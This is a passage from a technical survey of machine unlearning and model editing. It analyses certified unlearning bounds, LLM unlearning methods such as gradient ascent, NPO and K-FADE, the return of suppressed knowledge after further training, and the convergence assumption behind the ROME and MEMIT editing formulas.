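Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, extended Newton removal to non-convex losses. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who measured gradients on ImageNet.) They keep the length of the weight vector below a limit C during training and add damping λ to the Hessian. For networks that have not converged, they assume that the gradient norm is at most G where training stopped. They then bound the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights by

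(2C(MC + λ) + G)/(λ + λ_min) + (16√(ln(p/ρ)) (λ + L)/(λ + λ_min) + 1/16)(2LC + G).

Here L limits the curvature, M limits how quickly the Hessian changes, λ_min is the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue, p is the number of weights, and ρ is the probability that the bound fails. The bound was compared with the actual distance for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, with C = 20.

| Damping λ | Bound on the distance | Actual distance |
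|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,078 | 26.51 |
| 10 | 390 | 26.18 |
| 100 | 78 | 26.17 |
| 1,000 | 47.0 | 26.17 |
| 10,000 | 43.8 | 26.17 |

Two weight vectors of length at most 20 are at most 40 apart, so leaving the model unchanged guarantees a smaller distance from the retrained model than any row of the table does. The smallest actual distance came with damping of 10,000, which makes the step so short that the weights hardly move. The Newton step therefore brought the network no closer to the retrained one, probably because retraining from scratch led to a different region of the loss.

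The table also seems to predate Zhang and colleagues' correction to the formula, which multiplied part of the second term by λ + L. For a network with a million weights, the corrected bound at λ = 10,000 is about 2,600, using their choice of L = M = 1 and a failure probability of 0.1. Non-convergence that leaves a residual gradient of 1 would add only about 64, which looks small only because the rest of the bound is so loose.

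Zhang and colleagues' proof for non-converged networks has a gap at the point derived above. It uses the shortcut from the first section, computing the retained data's gradient from the forget set's, and so leaves out the original model's residual gradient. Adding a term similar in size to the existing terms that contain G would repair the proof. Their method for a series of removal requests avoids the problem by computing the retained gradient in full because, as they explain, the weights are no longer at a minimum after the first removal.

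### Going back to a checkpoint

*Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) describes a method that does not require a Hessian or a model at a minimum of its loss. The developer saves the weights K steps before training ends. When a removal request arrives, the developer loads that checkpoint, trains for K steps on the retained data, and adds noise. The original model also needs noise before anyone uses it. If no checkpoint was saved, the developer can reconstruct one by solving for the weights before each of the last K steps, provided that training used plain gradient descent.

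The proof follows the gap between the original run and a run that never used the forget set. In the first T − K steps, the m examples in the forget set can widen the gap by about 2ηmG/n per step, where G now limits the gradient of any single example. From the checkpoint on, both runs use the same data, so nothing new is added. But the gap may keep growing by a factor of 1 + ηL per step, which is the multiplier for a direction with curvature −L. The required noise is

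σ = (2mG/(Ln)) · h(K) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε,

h(K) = ((1 + ηLn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1)(1 + ηL)^K.

Mu and Klabjan applied this to a network with 136,000 weights that predicts the length of hospital stays. They estimated L as 0.21 and G as 0.59, and trained for about 3,600 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, over which the growth factor reaches about 1,700. If the developer removes 1 per cent of the data and repeats every training step except the first, the formula still requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1 in every weight at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Mu and Klabjan's main comparisons used a standard deviation of 0.01.

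The theorem also requires a learning rate η of at most about 1/(2L) when the forget set is small. L is at least as large as the sharpness, so the sharpness can be at most about a quarter of the stability limit 2/η. A network trained at the edge of stability cannot meet this condition, so the certificate would not cover it.

The theorem applies only to training that uses all the data at every step. Mu and Klabjan (2025), in *Descend or Rewind?*, extend it to minibatches by assuming that the two runs draw the same batches as far as possible. Their bound on the distance between the runs holds only on average, and turning it into a certificate multiplies the noise by 1/√δ, which is about 316 at δ = 0.00001. They also prove a guarantee for ordinary fine-tuning from the final weights, but only for strongly convex losses. On other losses, fine-tuning can get stuck at a stationary point.

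### Noise and records during training

Langevin unlearning, which Eli Chien and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds noise at every step of training and unlearning. It relies on the weights settling into a unique distribution rather than at a minimum. Unlearning continues the noisy training on the retained data until the distribution is close to the one that retraining would give. The method requires a smooth loss and bounded weights. Mu and Klabjan did not test it because Chien and colleagues describe their non-convex bound as "not tight enough to be applied in practice".

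Hessian-free unlearning is a certified version of the forward unrolling described in the last section, and it stores a separate vector for every training example. Removing an example means adding its vector and some noise to the weights, which takes a fraction of a second. But in one of Mu and Klabjan's experiments, with 32,000 face images and 11 million weights, the vectors would take up 1.4 terabytes. They stored vectors only for the images they planned to remove, and training still took 4.2 days, compared with 4.6 hours for Rewind-to-Delete. The noise bound also grows with the number of training steps when the loss is not convex.

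### Noisy fine-tuning from any starting point

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, assume nothing about the loss or how the model was trained, so their proof holds even if the gradient is not zero at the trained weights. They first shrink the weight vector if it is longer than C₀. Then they fine-tune on the retained data, with a cap C₁ on the length of each gradient, weight decay λ, and fresh noise at every step. Any two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart after the shrinking, and the cap limits how much further apart the gradients can push them, so enough noisy steps make the results hard to distinguish.

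As Mu and Klabjan point out in *Descend or Rewind?*, this satisfies a weaker definition than the one above. The weaker definition compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy fine-tuning, instead of with the retrained model itself. Replacing all the weights with random numbers would also satisfy it.

At ε = 1, Koloskova and colleagues tested networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights. After noisy fine-tuning they continued with ordinary training, and the larger network reached 50 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 23 epochs, while retraining needed 30 epochs. They also used a frozen ResNet-18, trained on public images, with three new layers on top. This network reached 60 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 after 32 epochs, while retraining needed 34.

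These savings probably do not come from anything the original model had learned. In the CIFAR-10 run that Koloskova and colleagues describe in detail, the learning rate is 0.01 and λ is 50, so weight decay halves the weights at every step. After 30 steps, almost nothing of the starting weights remains. The capped gradients contribute a vector of length at most 0.2, while the accumulated noise has a length of about 41. The result is close to a random starting point, and its advantage over retraining may come only from the scale of the random weights. Running the same procedure on an untrained network would test this.

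Dolgova and Stich (2026) give a general argument for the same suspicion in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*. The guarantee holds for every starting point, including random weights. If noisy fine-tuning turns a trained model into an accurate unlearned one in T steps, it must therefore do almost as well from random weights. At ε = 1, if it fails 10 per cent of the time from the trained model, it fails at most about 27 per cent of the time from random weights. T steps are then enough to train a good model from scratch, so unlearning is not much faster than retraining.

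In Dolgova and Stich's test on ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, noisy fine-tuning cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88 per cent to below 20, and 300 further steps of ordinary training did not restore it. They propose adding noise to one block of weights at a time and replacing the worst-case distance 2C₀ with a measured one. To measure it, they train ten pairs of networks. Both networks in a pair use the same random choices, but only one is trained on a set of data comparable to the forget set. They then take a high value from the ten distances between paired networks.

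With both changes, a network made to forget one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes reached 83.4 per cent test accuracy, compared with 86.1 for retraining, and unlearning took 0.85 minutes instead of 46. However, measuring the distance takes many training runs and would need repeating for a very different kind of forget set. The guarantee also holds only if the measured distance is large enough for the actual request.

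### Are the guarantees meaningful in practice?

The table below compares the methods. AUC is a score on which random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect classification gets 1.

| Method | Main assumptions | What training must provide | Largest model in these tests | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton removal | Convex loss, exact minimum | A secret random term in the loss | Linear model on frozen features | Accuracy 88.6% to 83.3% at ε = 1 |
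| Damped Newton step | Limits on curvature and how fast it changes | Weights within a fixed radius | ResNet18 | Accuracy 93.3% to 92.9%, with ε of at least 100 |
| Rewind-to-Delete | Limits on curvature and gradients | A checkpoint | ResNet-18, 11 million weights | AUC 0.984 to 0.953 after repeating 74% of training |
| Langevin unlearning | Smooth loss, bounded weights | Noise at every step | Mainly logistic regression | No usable bound for networks |
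| Hessian-free unlearning | Limits on curvature and gradients | A vector for every example | ResNet-18, with vectors for only some images | AUC 0.974 to 0.965 |
| Noisy fine-tuning | None about the loss | Nothing | ViT-Tiny | Accuracy 88% to below 20% |

The small losses in accuracy for deep networks come with certificates that guarantee very little. Zhang and colleagues report values of ε between 100 and 5,000, with δ between 0.1 and 1. Even at ε = 100, the certificate would allow for a test that almost never fails to tell the two models apart. Mu and Klabjan acknowledge that every certified method in their experiments gave reasonable accuracy only at very high ε, and they treat ε in those experiments as a relative setting without a specific meaning.

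The constants in the bounds are another problem. Nobody knows how to calculate the largest possible curvature of a deep network, so Zhang and colleagues set L and M to 1. They measured the Hessian of their smallest network on random minibatches and found a norm of about 12, which contradicts L = 1. Mu and Klabjan estimate L by shifting the trained weights randomly 100 times, which can miss higher curvature elsewhere. Their printed formula divides the change in weights by the change in gradients, which inverts the definition of L, though this may be a misprint.

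When researchers set the noise by hand, the removal step may do almost nothing. For their ResNet18, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,000 of 73,257 images and used damping of 2,000. Even if the forget set's average gradient had a length of 100, the step would be shorter than 0.001 unless the network had extremely negative curvature, while the added noise has a length of about 3.3. Any forgetting therefore comes mainly from the noise, which affects all the data equally.

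Tests of the finished models support this. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues' network had an accuracy on the forget set of 88.0 per cent before unlearning and 87.8 per cent after, compared with 82.7 per cent for retraining. These are averages of only three runs and vary by about three points, but the unlearned model looks more like the original than the retrained one. Mu and Klabjan ran the same method on a network that classifies photographs of celebrities as male or female. Its AUC on the people to be forgotten went from 0.9956 to 0.9949. In their own network, full retraining lowered the corresponding score from 0.999 to 0.946.

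A membership inference attack tests for leaks more directly, by using a model's outputs to guess whether particular data were in its training set. One version compares the outputs before and after unlearning. In the celebrity experiment, it had an AUC of 0.97 against the damped Newton step without noise. But it also had an AUC of 0.81 against a model retrained without the removed people's data, which could not have leaked anything about them. Mu and Klabjan explain that such attacks also respond to ordinary differences between groups of people.

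The attack's score should therefore be compared with its score against a retrained model, not with 0.5. If the certified model includes noise, the retrained model should too. With noise of 0.01, the attack scored 0.76 against full retraining and between 0.68 and 0.77 against Rewind-to-Delete, depending on how far back Rewind-to-Delete went. This attack gives no clear sign that Rewind-to-Delete leaks more than retraining. Another attack might still find a difference, and only a certificate with a small ε could rule that out.

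### Recent work on convex losses

The survey *SoK* (2026) still describes non-convexity as a key barrier to certified unlearning. Some recent proofs remove other restrictions but still assume convexity. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) replaces the single Newton step with a version of Newton's method that converges quickly even when the models before and after removal are far apart. It also shapes the noise to match the Hessian instead of adding the same amount in every direction. Its example is logistic or exponential regression with a linear model.

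*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) suggests a way to extend such proofs to some non-convex losses. The minimum after the data is removed would have to lie in the same basin as the original, and the loss would have to be strongly convex throughout that basin. Neither condition is likely to hold for the language models in which Cai and colleagues found negative curvature throughout pretraining.

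An owner may also have lost the training data or no longer be allowed to keep it. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) addresses this case but assumes a smooth, strongly convex loss. Without the retained data, the owner of an unfinished network can't measure the residual gradient in the derivation above, and so can't tell how much noise is needed to hide it.

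## What happens when language models are made to unlearn?

Certificates for deep networks still guarantee very little, so developers who want a language model to unlearn something usually fine-tune it and then test its answers. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by moving the weights at each step in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set.

### Between two losses

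At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of the retain set and the forget set cancel each other, but neither gradient need be zero. At θ = 4 in the five-number example, the 8 has a gradient of −4 and the gradients of the other four numbers add up to +4, so the weight minimizes the total loss but not the loss on the 8 or the loss on the other four. In an unfinished model, the two gradients do not cancel.

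Both would vanish if the network fitted every example perfectly, which no language model can do with ordinary text. The retain set is also often a stand-in for the real training data. In one experiment, *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) uses Wikipedia articles to represent what the model should keep. The model learned from a far wider mixture of text, so we have no reason to expect a zero gradient on those articles.

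A small forget set that the model memorised during fine-tuning comes closest to an exception. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the correct word's logit has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. At p = 0.99 the magnitude is 0.01, so gradient ascent starts slowly. As p falls, the magnitude grows towards 1, and the loss, −log p, has no upper limit.

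Gradient ascent therefore has no natural stopping point. In the five-number example, each step of ascent on the 8 at a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies the distance between θ and 8 by 1.1. Starting from 4, θ passes the retrained value of 3 between the second and third steps and reaches −2.4 after ten.

Gradient difference, a common variant, adds ordinary training on the retain set with a strength of λ. For the 8, it minimises

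−½(θ − 8)² + ½λ(θ − 3)².

If λ is 1 or less, θ still falls forever. At λ = 2 it settles at −2, and at λ = 5 it settles at 1.75. It approaches 3 only as λ grows without limit, when the forget set no longer matters.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) instead shrinks the gradient as the forgotten text becomes less likely. Its gradient is 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ) times that of gradient ascent, where r is the text's current probability divided by its original probability. With β = 1, this factor drops to 0.18 once the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value. This slows the collapse, but the factor depends on the probability the original model gave the text, not on the one a retrained model would give.

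### Missing targets

The loss on a forgotten example should rise only until it matches the loss of a model trained without the forget set, but nobody knows that value without retraining. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) calls this the missing targets problem. The target also differs between examples. If a forgotten photograph has near-duplicates in the retain set, a retrained network would still classify it correctly, so its loss should hardly change, while the loss on a unique photograph may need to rise a lot.

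Sometimes the loss on the removed data should even fall. Suppose training on the five numbers stopped at θ = 3 and we remove the 4. Full retraining on 0, 2, 6 and 8 brings θ to 4, where the error on the removed number is zero. Gradient ascent on the removed number's loss moves θ the other way. Unfinished training makes the problem worse here because the right change includes the training that was left undone.

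Georgiev and colleagues tracked individual CIFAR-10 images while SCRUB, a popular unlearning method, ran on an image classifier. The classifier's outputs came closest to those of a retrained model at different times for different images, and many then overshot, so no single stopping time suited every image.

Their remedy is to give the network target outputs. In an idealised test, they took these targets from a network retrained without the forget set, then fine-tuned the original network to match them on the forget set and a sample of the retain set. This took less than 5 per cent of the computation of full retraining, and a retain sample of 4 per cent of the training data was large enough. The outputs for individual images rarely overshot their targets, because the error being minimised is zero at the target.

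A practical method has to predict the outputs of a network retrained without the forget set. Georgiev and colleagues trained networks on many random subsets of the data and fitted a linear model, called a datamodel, that estimates how each training example changes a given output. Fine-tuning towards the predicted outputs worked nearly as well as fine-tuning towards the real ones. When the forget set contained related images, predicting each image's loss from its own removal alone was not enough, because removing the related images also changes that loss.

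This approach does not require the network to be at a minimum, because the datamodels are fitted to real training runs, whether or not those runs reached one. But Georgiev and colleagues used between 1,000 and 40,000 retrained networks to fit them, which rules the method out for large language models. A substitute called TRAK takes about a thousandth of the computation but gives worse results. It also approximates the influence function, so it again assumes that the network is at a minimum.

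### Newton steps that explode

Second-order methods try to calculate how far to move the weights instead of searching for a stopping time. In *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks?*, Bui, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined the Newton step on the retain set's loss and found that the Hessian of Llama-2, fine-tuned on a small question set, had eigenvalues heavily concentrated near zero, some of them negative. The Newton step divides slope by curvature, so it can become very large when the curvature is close to zero. For example, a slope of 0.1 and a curvature of 0.0001 give a step of 1,000, and adding damping of 0.001 to the curvature only shortens it to about 91.

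They measured the result on an image classifier with 20,728 weights, few enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The task was to make it forget one of ten kinds of clothing.

| Method | Average length of step | Accuracy on retained classes |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | – | 91.2% |
| Newton step ignoring zero eigenvalues | 3,709 | 8.9% |
| Newton step with damping of 0.001 | 839 | 10.1% |
| Cubic-regularised step | 0.36 | 88.7% |
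| Cubic-regularised step, minibatch version | 0.38 | 90.9% |

The cubic-regularised step adds the penalty (M/6)‖δ‖³ to the quadratic approximation of the loss, where M limits how quickly the Hessian changes. The solution is a Newton step with damping of (M/2)‖δ‖, so a longer step receives more damping. With M = 5, the step of 1,000 shrinks to 0.2. If the curvature is −0.01 instead, the step is still about 0.2 and goes downhill. The user has to choose M instead of the damping. Bui and colleagues set M to 5 for the clothing images and 400 for Llama-2.

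The minibatch version computes gradients on the retain set directly, so it does not rely on the shortcut that holds only at a minimum. It is guaranteed to approach a point where the retain set's loss has almost no slope and no strongly negative curvature. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the same loss as a retrained model is necessary for unlearning but not sufficient. A network can have a low loss on the retain set and still carry information from the forget set, and Georgiev and colleagues point out that further training on the retain set alone hardly changes a network's predictions on the forget set.

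The language-model test used TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. Developers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to remove some authors. After five successive removals from Llama-2, the answers about forgotten authors had a word overlap of 0.46 with the originals, compared with 0.39 for retraining and 0.63 for the unedited model. NPO reduced the overlap to 0.03, well below retraining, and did equally badly on the retained authors.

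A membership inference attack gave a less encouraging result, scoring 99.9 out of 100 against the unlearned model and 87.8 against the retrained one. Bui and colleagues attribute the high score to differences between the forgotten questions and the comparison questions, but those differences affect the retrained model too, so they cannot explain the 12-point gap.

### From one influence step to repeated steps

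Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SOUL*, started from the influence formula. They found that a single influence step did not make a language model forget TOFU authors satisfactorily, and attributed this to the approximations and to taking only one step. Their method instead takes many small second-order steps to raise the loss on the forget set and lower it on the retain set. It keeps only the diagonal of an approximate Hessian, so it ignores interactions between weights, and it caps the change in each weight.

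With gradient difference as the objective, accuracy on the forgotten authors fell from 85 to 10 per cent, while an ordinary optimiser lowered it only to 73. Accuracy on retained authors fell from 86 to 72 per cent, or to 77 with the ordinary optimiser. But the model answered a question about a forgotten author with a row of brackets, whereas a model never trained on her would make up a plausible answer. Jia and colleagues' score for forgetting increases with the difference between forgotten and retained authors, so it cannot detect this kind of overshooting.

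McKinney and colleagues measured the distance from a retrained model instead. Their method, K-FADE, raises the loss on the forget set while penalising any change in the model's outputs on the retain set. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is never negative and is zero at the starting weights, so its gradient there is zero whether or not training reached a minimum. For a small change δ in the weights, the penalty is about ½δᵀGδ, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix. The best direction is therefore (G + λI)⁻¹∇F, where F is the loss on the forget set and λ is the usual damping.

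The PBRF uses the same device, which here justifies K-FADE as a way to suppress outputs with few side effects. The same step still assumes convergence if it is used to estimate the result of retraining, and McKinney and colleagues offer no guarantee for that use.

The table shows their results for removing a tenth of the authors in TOFU from Llama-2. Forget quality is the p-value of a test that compares how strongly the unlearned and retrained models prefer right answers to wrong ones. Values near 1 mean the test found no difference. SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO.

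| Model | Word overlap, forgotten authors | Word overlap, retained authors | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.41 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.59 | 0.70 | below 0.0001 |
| Gradient difference | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.0003 |
| SimNPO | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| SOUL | 0.02 | 0.45 | below 0.0001 |
| K-FADE | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.85 |

Gradient ascent erased too little here, but it erased too much when McKinney and colleagues removed only 5% of the authors, with an overlap of 0.31 compared with 0.40 for retraining. K-FADE, with a single step, came closest to retraining on forget quality, but its overlap on retained authors was barely half that of the retrained model. When asked what genre a forgotten author wrote in, the K-FADE model repeated her first name, while the retrained model named a genre.

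The lack of a target also makes it hard to choose the length of the step. McKinney and colleagues tried a range of lengths and reported the one with the highest product of forget quality and general usefulness. Computing forget quality requires a retrained model, which someone who needs unlearning does not have.

The WMDP benchmark uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and it has no retrained model to match. Eight K-FADE steps cut the accuracy of Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, from 64 to 30 per cent on biology and from 45 to 28 per cent on cybersecurity. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 58.4 to 57.2 per cent. Two earlier methods suppressed the answers equally well but changed the model's replies to ordinary instructions about twice as much.

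### Spending effort where it matters

Influence scores can also be used to weight the examples to be forgotten. *IMU* (Influence-guided Machine Unlearning; Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) weights gradient ascent on each example by how much removing that example would raise the loss on the whole forget set, and gives no weight to examples with negative scores. The method uses no retained data, and it computes influence only for the last layer, treating the rest of the network as fixed. Fan and colleagues report the same degree of forgetting as uniform ascent, with 30 per cent better performance elsewhere on average.

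The loss is convex in the last layer alone, so it has no negative curvature there, but its gradient need not be zero. This may matter little for the weights, since an error common to all examples leaves their order unchanged. The cut-off at zero is more sensitive to such an error. In the earlier example, where training stopped at θ = 3, the shared error gave two of the five numbers the wrong sign. IMU also still has no target for deciding when to stop.

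Other examples may not need unlearning. Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *When unlearning is free*, use influence estimates to drop examples from the forget set before unlearning begins. One criterion is self-influence, which measures how much less often a model gets an example right if it wasn't trained on that example. If self-influence is close to zero, a model retrained without the example would behave the same on it, so the current loss is already the target. They report that this reduces computing time by up to about half, with similar accuracy and similar scores on membership inference attacks.

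The theory assumes a unique minimum, which the paper acknowledges training may not reach. Under that assumption, as the forget set's share of the data falls, the error of the estimate shrinks with the square of that share, while the effect itself shrinks only in proportion to it. The definition of self-influence has a separate weakness. If a person's record appears three times, removing any one copy changes almost nothing, but removing all three may change a lot.

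### Does the order of training matter?

Fine-tuning usually happens in stages, and two models can see the same data in different orders. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that a single local unlearning method, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set, cannot in general make both models behave like a retrained model.

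The proof concerns linear regression with more weights than examples. One model trains on dataset A and then on B, the other on B and then on A. At each stage a penalty keeps the weights near their previous values, so the two models end up a distance Δ apart. Both then follow gradient ascent on the same forget set. The recorded answers appear in both updates and cancel when one subtracts them, and the difference becomes

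Δₜ = (I + ηC)ᵗ Δ₀,

where C is the Hessian of the forget set's loss. C has no negative eigenvalues, so every multiplier is at least 1. Yu and colleagues show that Δ₀ almost always has a component in a direction where the multiplier exceeds 1. The gap then grows exponentially, and so does the difference between the two models' predictions. Once they are far enough apart, at most one of them can be close to any given retrained model.

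The same growth occurs in the five-number example. If one training history ended at θ = 4 and another at θ = 3, gradient ascent on the 8 at a learning rate of 0.1 widens the gap from 1 to 2.6 after ten steps and to 117 after fifty. Ordinary training on the 8 at the same rate would have shrunk it. Ascent reverses the sign of the curvature, so differences grow fastest in the directions that training corrects fastest.

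The result depends on Δ₀ being nonzero. If both histories had reached the unique minimum of a strictly convex loss on all the data, they would have produced the same model regardless of order. Order can affect the model when training is unfinished, but also after full convergence if the network has many minima. The theorem also compares both models with a single retrained model. If order matters, each history arguably has its own retrained counterpart, and the theorem does not rule out that each model matches its own.

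That objection does not apply to the experiments. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights in four stages: following instructions, TOFU facts, mathematics, and polite refusals of unsafe requests. They put the refusal stage first, second, third or last, kept the other stages in the same order, and then made the models unlearn the refusals. Without the refusal stage, all four training histories are the same, so there is only one retrained model to match.

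The outcomes differed widely with the order of training. After one epoch of gradient ascent on Llama 8B, the average log probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when the refusals came first in training and by 2.9 when they came last. The change in accuracy on grade-school mathematics varied between orders by 24 percentage points for the 13-billion-weight Llama and 28 points for the largest Qwen. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the refusals came last.

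Small gradients may explain part of this recency effect, since the model has just fitted the refusals when ascent begins. They cannot explain all the differences, because some Llama models with nearly identical initial predictions still diverged within a few steps.

The order of training also affected whether the forgetting spread to other wordings. Yu and colleagues taught a Llama model two wordings of the same unwanted answer and a refusal, in all six possible orders, then made it unlearn one wording. In the two orders where the model had learned that wording first, both wordings became less likely. In the other four, only the unlearned wording did.

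### Does the knowledge return?

A model that avoids one wording but keeps another has lost very little knowledge, and further training can show this. McKinney and colleagues continued training three unlearned versions of Zephyr, made with K-FADE and two earlier methods, on ordinary text. After 200 steps, nearly all of the original accuracy on the hazardous-biology questions had returned. For the two earlier methods, Wikipedia text alone was enough. K-FADE held up best against Wikipedia text but not against harmless biology papers. Two hundred steps on Wikipedia text could hardly teach specialised biology to a model that had lost it, so the edits must have left most of the knowledge in the weights.

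A model with two weights, a and b, shows how an unlearned answer can return even if the original training converged perfectly. Let the strength of the unwanted answer be ab, and let all other text require b = 1, so that the retain set's loss is ½(b − 1)². Training ends at a = b = 1, an exact minimum. Setting b to 0 removes the answer, but further training on the retain set brings b back to 1, and the answer returns in full because a never changed. Setting a to 0 also removes the answer, and further training on the retain set doesn't restore it because the retain set's loss doesn't depend on a.

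Lowering both weights equally to 0.5, as a plain gradient step would, reduces the answer to 0.25. Training on the retain set then restores b, which doubles the answer to 0.5. A Gauss-Newton step with damping of 0.01 changes almost only a, where the retain set has no curvature, so the answer stays at about 0.25. However, text on a related subject may also depend on a, and training on it may raise a again. This would explain why K-FADE resists training on Wikipedia text but is weak against training on biology papers, although no study has tested this.

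An answer can also strengthen because training was unfinished. If training had stopped at b = 0.8, further training on the retain set would strengthen the answer from 0.8 to 1 without any edit. The residual gradient keeps moving the weights and may also change the effect of an edit. To separate unfinished training from suppression wearing off, one would continue training the unedited model, the edited model and a model that never saw the forget set, all on the same text. A rise in the unedited model would reflect unfinished training, a rise in the model that never saw the forget set would reflect new learning, and any further rise in the edited model would reflect suppression wearing off.

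McKinney and colleagues included the unedited model as a control, but not a version of Zephyr that had never been trained on relevant biology, which would require a new pretraining run. They also did not vary how close the model was to convergence. Their results are strong evidence of shallow suppression but provide little evidence about how much unfinished training contributes.

### Flat regions and repeated edits

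If a small change to the unlearned weights can restore an answer, one remedy is to look for weights surrounded by a wide region where the answer stays suppressed. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that favours such regions by lowering the highest loss within a distance ρ of the weights θ, rather than the loss at θ alone. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) and *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) apply this method to unlearning. Resistance to later training depends on the sharpness of the forgetting objective, which can differ from the sharpness of the training loss.

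In the two-weight model, the answer and its slope are both zero at a = b = 0, so the answer is harder to restore with a small move there than at the other two silenced points, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Retained training from a = b = 0 brings back b but not a, and the answer stays silent. This is encouraging, but sensitivity to small moves does not reliably predict whether the answer will return. The other two points are equally sensitive, yet retained training fully restores the answer from (1, 0) and not at all from (0, 1). The outcome depends on where later training moves the weights and how far, which may be well beyond ρ.

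Developers who keep control of the weights can also repeat the edit. McKinney and colleagues subtracted the original weights from the unlearned ones, then added the difference to the model once it had been trained further. This lowered accuracy on the biology questions again, and it worked better for K-FADE than for the two earlier methods. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model on its own servers could do this after every job. Repeating the edit would not help with a model whose weights are public, because whoever fine-tunes that model can leave the edit out.

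## Do direct edits to a model's weights need a minimum?

Unlearning makes an old answer less likely, but developers often want the model to give a particular new answer, such as the name of a company's new chief executive. Methods for editing facts calculate a change to one or a few weight matrices that should produce the new answer and leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. The best-known formulas were first derived by assuming that training had already made those matrices optimal.

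### A layer as a table of facts

Each layer of a transformer contains a small network with two weight matrices. The first matrix helps turn the model's representation of a token into a vector called a key. The second, W, multiplies the key to give a value, which the layer adds to the representation. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats W as a lookup table. If k is the key for "Space Needle", then Wk should contain the information the layer stores about the Space Needle, including that it is in Seattle.

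"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested which layers matter for recalling facts by running GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements and adding noise to the subject's name. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. The experiment then restored one internal state at a time. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. The feed-forward networks in the middle layers contributed far more to the recovery than attention did.

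Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), starts by averaging the subject's key over 50 short random prefixes. It then uses gradient descent to find a value v that makes the model give the new answer. This search changes only v, not the weights, and it penalises changes in how the model describes the subject in general. Finally, ROME changes W so that the key k gives exactly v:

Δ = (v − Wk) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

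Here C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys of facts to preserve. ROME estimates C from Wikipedia text.

A table with two weights shows what C does. Let W = (3, 0), and let the old keys be nine copies of (1, 0) and one of (0, 1), so C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal. We want the new key (1, 1) to give 10, but it gives 3. The formula adds (0.7, 6.3) to the weights, so nine tenths of the change goes to the weight that the old keys rarely use.

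### The step that assumes a minimum

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extends this approach to thousands of facts at once. Put the old keys and values in the columns of K₀ and M₀, and the new ones in K₁ and M₁. The derivation supposes that pretraining has set the original weights W₀ to the least-squares fit, which minimises ‖WK₀ − M₀‖². The slope of this error is then zero, so

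W₀K₀K₀ᵀ = M₀K₀ᵀ.

The edited weights W₀ + Δ should be the least-squares fit to the old and new pairs together:

(W₀ + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = M₀K₀ᵀ + M₁K₁ᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the unknown old values M₀. With C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ, the result is

Δ = (M₁ − W₀K₁)K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

The subtraction works only if W₀ is the least-squares fit to the old pairs. Otherwise the extra term (M₀ − W₀K₀)K₀ᵀ is added to (M₁ − W₀K₁)K₁ᵀ. This extra term is minus half the gradient of the squared error on the old pairs, so including it would finish training the layer, just as including the term missing from the influence formula would finish training the network.

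The usual derivation of ROME makes the same assumption. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still states it when explaining MEMIT, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses it for models that generate text by filling in masked words.

Nobody can check the assumption directly, because the keys and values that pretraining stored are unknown. Meng and colleagues use a method that doesn't need the values, and they estimate C₀ from a sample of the layer's inputs. The assumption might not hold even if pretraining converged perfectly, because pretraining minimises the error in predicting text, not the error of one layer's lookup table.

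### The same formula without the assumption

Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, start from a different goal. They want the layer's current outputs on the old keys, W₀K₀, to stay as they are, whether or not those outputs are the best ones. The edit therefore minimises

λ‖(W₀ + Δ)K₀ − W₀K₀‖² + ‖(W₀ + Δ)K₁ − M₁‖²,

where λ sets how strongly to protect the old outputs. The protection term simplifies to λ‖ΔK₀‖², which has zero slope at Δ = 0 for any W₀. Setting the slope of the whole expression to zero gives

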